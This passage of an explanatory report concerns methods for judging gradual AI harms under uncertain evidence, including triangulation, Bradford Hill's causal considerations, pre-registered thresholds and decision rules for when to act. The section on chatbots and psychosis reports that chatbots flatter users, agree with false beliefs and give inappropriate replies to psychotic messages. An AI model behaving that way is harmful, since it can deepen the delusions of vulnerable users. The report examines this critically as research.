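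AI's effects on institutions would be harder to track than the recent decline in democracy in two respects. Political scientists had rated many countries for years before that decline, so they had a baseline, but hardly anyone measured how carefully officials checked decisions before AI began to draft them. Researchers also broadly agree that a democracy needs fair elections and independent courts, but not on how much of a judge's work AI can do before the judge has lost influence.

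### When people manage to the indicator

Any indicator becomes less useful when the people it measures have a reason to improve the figure. Economists call this *Goodhart's law*. If judges punish lawyers only for citing cases that don't exist, law firms will buy software that checks whether cases exist, and false descriptions of real cases will remain. A company that knows which keywords an assessor will search for can quickly add them to its documents. A government that wants to look democratic can run orderly elections while it weakens the courts, which may be one reason election scores predict so little.

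Random checks are harder to game. If nobody knows which filings the court librarian will examine, a lawyer's safest option is to get all of them right. Planted mistakes are also harder to game if the testers keep changing them. An official who learns that the fake claims always have a misspelt address will soon catch them all and may still approve everything else unread.

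## Weighing conflicting evidence and deciding when to act

Indicators that nobody has gamed can still conflict. One study found that doctors got worse at colonoscopy after using an AI detector, while two others found no clear loss. Counting the studies on each side is a poor way to settle the question, because several studies with the same flaw provide little more evidence than one. Hospitals, schools and governments also have to decide what to do before researchers agree.

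### Methods with different flaws

Someone who steps on a faulty bathroom scale three times gets the same wrong weight each time. She would learn more by trying a different scale. Researchers call this idea *triangulation*, which Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define as combining several methods whose main sources of bias are unrelated.

Agreement between methods counts most when their biases would push the results in opposite directions. Suppose a hospital compares its doctors before and after it adopts AI, and the later patients happen to have fewer growths to find, which would exaggerate any loss of skill. A trial with volunteers might understate the loss, because the doctors who have lost the most skill refuse to take part. If both studies find a loss of 3 percentage points, neither bias easily explains the result.

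When methods with opposite biases disagree, the truth may lie between their results. The Polish colonoscopy study's fall of 6 points could be too large because the patients changed. The Norwegian fall of about 1 point could be too small because any improvements over time would have hidden part of a loss. Chance could also explain the gap, so the disagreement is a reason to run a better study, but the true fall can't be calculated from these two results.

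Methods can also agree because they share a bias, as *Triangulation in biomedical research* warns. The Danish and Tennessee searches of psychiatric records found similar rates of delusions made worse by chatbots, but both relied on what clinicians happened to write down. If clinicians in both places missed nine cases out of ten, the rates would still be similar.

*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing the methods in advance, running them side by side and interpreting the results together. Someone who picks from finished studies can too easily choose the ones that agree.

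Randomised trials don't automatically settle a dispute either. In research on social media, observational studies often find worrying associations, while trials tend to find small, conflicting or no effects. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that summaries usually favour the trials' results. But trials on individual users can miss effects on whole groups of friends, so both kinds of study could be right.

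### Bradford Hill's nine considerations

In January 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill gave a lecture on how to tell whether something in the environment causes a disease or merely accompanies it. He had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, which nobody could prove by randomly assigning people to smoke. He suggested nine things to consider when judging whether any other explanation was at least as likely as cause and effect. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, stress that he did not intend them as a checklist.

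The table applies them to the claim that chatbots worsen psychosis.

| Consideration | Question | Chatbots and psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the link too strong for other causes to explain easily? | Unknown, because the record searches did not compare illness rates in similar people with and without chatbots |
| Consistency | Do different methods and places give the same result? | Partly, but the two record searches used much the same method |
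| Specificity | Does the suspected cause go with one particular effect? | No, and psychosis has many other causes |
| Temporality | Did the suspected cause come first? | Often unclear, since people who are becoming ill may turn to chatbots |
| Dose-response | Does more exposure go with more harm? | Not established, and heavy use could be a symptom |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes, chatbots can agree with false beliefs |
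| Coherence | Does the claim fit what else we know about the disease? | Yes, but so do other explanations |
| Experiment | Does removing the suspected cause reduce the harm? | Researchers have tested chatbots' replies, but not whether patients recover |
| Analogy | Do similar causes have similar effects? | Little help, since radio and television didn't answer back |

The mechanism is the best-supported part of the claim. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that a user's existing vulnerabilities combine with a chatbot's flattery and invented facts. In JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, all three versions of ChatGPT tested often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic messages. A bad reply could plausibly make a patient worse, but the test did not involve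 patients.

The claim is plausible but unproven. *The Parallel Consultation* reaches much the same conclusion about the published cases. Chatbots probably worsened the illness of some patients in the Vanderbilt count, but nobody knows how many would have become just as ill without one. Søren Østergaard, who led the Danish study, called his cases "the tip of the iceberg" in an article in Neuroscience News, but said that a causal link is hard to prove and needs research from many angles.

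### When the product keeps changing

Several of Bradford Hill's considerations are weaker for chatbots than for cigarettes, because companies update chatbots every few months, while cigarettes changed little when he was studying them. In the simulations that Bergson and colleagues cite, the newer GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely than GPT-4o to challenge delusions. A study of GPT-4o users might therefore find a strong effect while a study of GPT-5.2 Instant users finds none. Bradford Hill warned that a different result from a different inquiry doesn't refute the original evidence.

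Dose-response relationships also become harder to interpret, because an hour a day with a chatbot in 2024 was not the same dose as an hour a day in 2026. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying a feature they can measure in every version, such as how often a chatbot agrees with false statements.

Bradford Hill's temporality criterion applies to AI unchanged, since a cause must come before its effect. His experiment criterion also applies, and frequent updates can even help researchers test it. He asked whether fewer people fall ill after someone reduces the dust in a workshop. Similarly, a company could make its chatbot less flattering for a randomly chosen half of its users and compare how the two groups fare.

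Shimonovich and colleagues found little use for coherence and analogy, even for ordinary diseases. They also trusted dose-response evidence less than Bradford Hill did, because a confounder can produce the same pattern. For example, someone whose illness is getting worse may sleep less and so spend more of the night chatting with a chatbot.

They suggest replacing specificity with a *negative control*, a comparison where the suspected cause should make no difference. For example, researchers could check whether patients also watched far more online video in the weeks before they became psychotic. If they did, the rise in chatbot use might only reflect sleepless nights.

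### Deciding in advance what would count as harm

People who expect a harm can usually find something that looks like one, and people who expect none can always ask for more proof. Both are harder if researchers publish their plan first, including which results would count as harm and which as no harm.

A group of hospitals could plan to compare 3,400 colonoscopies before AI with 3,400 done without it afterwards. If doctors find growths in about 28% of patients, the 95% interval for the change will be about 2.1 points either side of the estimate. The hospitals could then agree to interpret the result as follows:

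| Estimated fall in detection | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.1 points | Detection fell, because the interval excludes zero |
| Between about 0.9 and 2.1 points | Undecided |
| Less than about 0.9 points | No serious loss, because the interval excludes a fall of 3 points |

The last row matters because a statistically insignificant result isn't by itself evidence of safety. Without that row, a sceptic could treat an inconclusive result as reassuring, and a worried doctor could dismiss a result that is reassuring. The hospitals would still need a comparison group to tell whether AI caused a fall.

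### Publishing results that find nothing

Suppose AI lowers detection by 2 percentage points, and many hospitals each measure the effect using 820 colonoscopies per period. Each estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a fall must reach about 4.3 points to be statistically significant. If journals publish only the significant falls, every published estimate will be more than twice the true fall.

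If journals published only the studies that found harm, readers would believe the harm is much larger than it is. A journal can prevent this by judging a study's plan and agreeing to publish the results, whatever they turn out to be. Companies should publish their null results too, but outsiders can notice missing results only if they know in advance which studies are planned.

### Joint studies by opponents

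Researchers who disagree can design a study together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who promoted this practice, called it *adversarial collaboration*. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that people's daily happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the data with Barbara Mellers as a neutral partner. In 2023 they reported that happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth or so of people.

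The same approach could help with the argument about remote work and young people's jobs, if both teams ran both analyses on both datasets. But joint studies are slow and need opponents who are willing to risk being proved wrong in public.

### The preprint that MIT disowned

None of these safeguards helps if the data are unreliable. In late 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released a preprint, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which described a large American company giving an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in an effectively random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The preprint also reported that 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work, which looked like a gradual harm.

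Newspapers covered the results, and two prominent MIT economists praised them. Then a computer scientist who knew the field asked how the experiment could have taken place as described. The economists took the concerns to MIT, which reviewed the work internally. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn. It did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy laws.

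The precise percentages and large sample made the preprint convincing, but neither was evidence that the data were real. A confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for invented or mislabelled records. Before anyone relies on a striking result, someone independent should confirm with the company that the experiment happened and recalculate the main figures from the raw data. Companies can't publish payroll records or private chats, but they could let a trusted outsider examine them.

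### A rule for deciding when to act

A regulator can't always wait for the evidence to become conclusive, and waiting has consequences too. A simple rule is to act when:

probability of harm × loss that acting would avert > cost of acting

Suppose a measure costs €1 million and would avert a loss of €20 million if the harm is real. The measure is worthwhile if the probability that the harm is real is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If the harm would cost €40 million but the measure would prevent only half of it, the loss to use in this calculation is still €20 million.

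A government that acts when the probability that a harm is real is just over 5% will usually be responding to a false alarm. Over 20 such cases, it spends 1 on each and prevents a loss of 20 about once, so it breaks even although about 19 of the measures were unnecessary. Similarly, insuring a home against fire isn't a mistake just because most people who do so never make a claim.

Measures with larger drawbacks need much better evidence. If banning chatbots from a country's schools would prevent the same loss of 20 but result in pupils losing tutoring worth 15, the ban would be justified only if the probability of harm exceeded 75%. The drawbacks counted should include such losses as well as the government's spending.

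The rule also shows why statistical significance is the wrong test for action. A result that just misses significance can justify a measure that imposes little burden, while a highly significant result may not justify a burdensome one.

But nobody knows how likely or how large the harm is. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI aren't meaningful, because no past data exist to check them against. A large enough imagined loss can also justify almost any expense, even if the loss is very unlikely. With a loss of a million, a probability of 1 in 100,000 would justify spending nearly 10 to prevent it.

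The rule is more useful for harms that researchers have begun to measure. It can also show when a disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If one expert puts the probability of harm at 10% and another at 40%, both should support a measure with a 5% threshold.

### When it pays to wait for data

Passing the threshold doesn't always mean that acting now is best, because better data may arrive soon. Suppose the probability of harm is 10%, the measure costs 1, and acting now would avert a loss of 20 over ten years. A study will settle the question in one year. The table shows the average net benefit of each choice:

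| Choice | If 2 of the 20 is lost in the first year | If 10 of the 20 is lost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Act now and pay 1, with no refund | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wait, and pay 1 only if the harm is real | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Act now for 0.1 a year, and stop if the harm isn't real | 1.8 | 1.8 |

In the second row, the harm has a 10% chance of being real. If it is, waiting averts a loss of 18 and costs 1, so the average benefit is 0.1 × 17, or 1.7. If half the loss comes in the first year, acting immediately is better than waiting, even with no refund.

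The measure that can be stopped does best in both columns, because it protects people during the study without committing them to the full burden of a permanent one. For example, a school could restrict chatbots for one year and let the rule expire unless the results support keeping it.

Permanent harms strengthen the case for acting early, while permanent measures strengthen the case for waiting.

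Waiting for more data is useful only if the data will arrive in time and could change the decision. A modest decline in scores on a yearly test can take about 15 years to detect, and by then the full loss would have occurred. The technology may also become harder to change in the meantime, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

### The evidence dilemma

The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls the choice between acting early and waiting the *evidence dilemma*. Bengio and colleagues argue that it arises because AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect and assess. They consider it most severe where scientific understanding is weakest. They don't say whether governments should act early or wait, because the report makes no policy recommendations.

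The report's timetable illustrates the problem, because it drew on evidence published before December 2025 and so could not include the Norwegian colonoscopy study or the Vanderbilt count. It described early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to trust AI answers too readily. Later studies may strengthen or weaken that conclusion before the next edition.

The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released in July 2026, warns that conclusive evidence may come too late to act on. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) adds that governments are basing decisions on sources that change rapidly and often conflict.

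Some of the missing evidence will not appear unless governments require it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can prevent people from gathering it, because companies have little reason to publish findings that embarrass them. It also points out that researchers tend to neglect effects that are hard to measure, which would include most gradual harms. It therefore recommends that the first rules should make companies disclose more and should support research into risks. Such rules are far less burdensome than a ban, so a much lower probability of harm is enough to justify them.

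### Testing remedies before the evidence is complete

The psychologist Amy Orben, who described the cycle of technology panics, has also proposed ways to speed up research on technology harms. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died by suicide in 2017. A coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, while scientists were still debating whether and how such technologies cause harm.

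The University of Cambridge describes the cycle that Orben and Matias want to break. Companies leave safety research to independent scientists, who lack money and data, so good evidence arrives late. Governments then struggle to regulate, and companies have even less reason to pay for the research.

They first propose public registries where people can report harms, as people already do for polluted water and car crashes. Officials could also add information about AI to existing records, such as death records. Registries could reveal new problems quickly, but like incident databases, they would miss harms that people don't notice. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* gives the example of someone who pays more than others for the same service and never finds out.

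Orben and Matias also want researchers to test remedies while they are still gathering evidence of harm. For example, a company could remind some users to take breaks and compare them with users who get no reminder. Little is lost if the reminders make no difference, and if they help, people benefit sooner and researchers get evidence about the cause.

Their third proposal is to lower the amount of evidence needed to begin such tests when a company obstructs independent research and hides its own safety testing. Panels of experts, members of the public or affected communities could decide how much evidence is enough. The lower requirement would give companies a reason to share data, since secrecy would no longer protect them from action.

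A company may withhold data to protect its users' privacy or its trade secrets, so secrecy doesn't prove harm. But the lower threshold of evidence is for testing a remedy, not for banning a product, so a mistake should usually be easy to correct. The proposal would be much riskier if governments used the same threshold for permanent restrictions.

### The danger of acting on a panic

A low threshold for action could make it easier to turn a passing fear into law. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), Grady and Castro argued that fear of a new technology rises, peaks and then fades as people get used to it. They pointed out that newspapers once blamed novels for murders and suicides, and that a physician in 1927 blamed jazz for tooth decay. They wanted governments to hold off on new rules aimed at generative AI until the panic passed. Campaigners may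 also exaggerate a danger because alarm helps them raise money.

These are good reasons to distrust public alarm as evidence. But Grady and Castro's historical examples are books, recorded sound and films, which most people now value. Examples such as leaded petrol and asbestos would support the opposite conclusion.

Calls for more evidence can be misused too. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who, speaking about tobacco in 1965, told the US Congress to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." Requests for evidence about AI aren't all dishonest just because they resemble his. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies. The decision rule also supports a high standard for such policies, since they are expensive and hard to reverse.

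### How far ahead to look

Acting before a harm is clear requires prediction, and predictions about technology have a poor record. The philosopher Seth Lazar gives several examples in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. People expected recommendation algorithms to trap everyone in "filter bubbles" of agreeable news, and AI-generated text to destroy democracy by itself. Both predictions assumed that a technology's design determines its effects, regardless of how people use it.

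Lazar still thinks some anticipation is necessary, because a harm may spread before anyone can develop a remedy. He would limit it to what he calls the *technological horizon*, meaning futures that people can reasonably understand from today's AI and institutions. Within that limit, he asks which features of a likely system could cause problems rather than predicting how society will turn out.

A hospital can see, without predicting the future of medicine, that doctors who use an AI detector might get less practice at finding growths, that the detector will sometimes fail, and that working without it a few days a month would reduce the risk. The prediction that people will permanently lose control of the economy depends on many more assumptions, so it gives weaker support for an expensive measure today.

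Lazar also argues that successful warnings can look like false alarms. Researchers warned early that algorithms could discriminate against minorities, and he believes the harm has been smaller than they feared partly because developers listened. That is plausible, but he doesn't show how much discrimination there would have been without the warnings. Anyone whose prediction fails could offer the same excuse, so people who issue a warning should say in advance what they expect to happen if nobody acts.

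The horizon doesn't settle every argument. Lazar thinks even AI that could transform every part of society may fall within it, because such AI will probably resemble today's systems, but he accepts that reasonable experts disagree.

### What governments and companies monitor in 2026

Several official bodies now collect evidence about AI. The UN panel's preliminary report covers seven areas, including jobs, democracy, and people's autonomy and flourishing. The panel's next annual report will inform an international meeting in New York in May 2027. The OECD groups news reports of AI incidents, and statistical agencies track employment and test scores. These efforts are broad, but each is limited by the evidence it uses.

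Some governments have also proposed or passed rules specifically for chatbots. According to the encyclopedia entry *Chatbot psychosis*, China's internet regulator proposed in December 2025 that services with more than a million users or 100,000 monthly active users undergo yearly safety tests and audits. In California, a law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. From July 2027, it will require companies to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. A rise in that figure could mean that more users are in distress or that chatbots have become better at recognising them.

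AI companies mostly monitor what their models can do and how people misuse them. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Most of this work is voluntary. OpenAI's figures on distress and Anthropic's study of disempowering conversations come closer to measuring gradual harm, but neither company has to repeat its analysis every year with the same definitions.

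The biggest gap is in measuring how people perform without AI. Schools still test pupils without it, but few employers regularly test their staff that way. Suppose a profession could run a small yearly test for 0.01, on the scale where the possible loss is 20. The test would be worthwhile if it had more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading someone to avert that loss. That threshold is low, even though the harm would have to be real, the test would have to detect it in time, and someone would have to act on the result.
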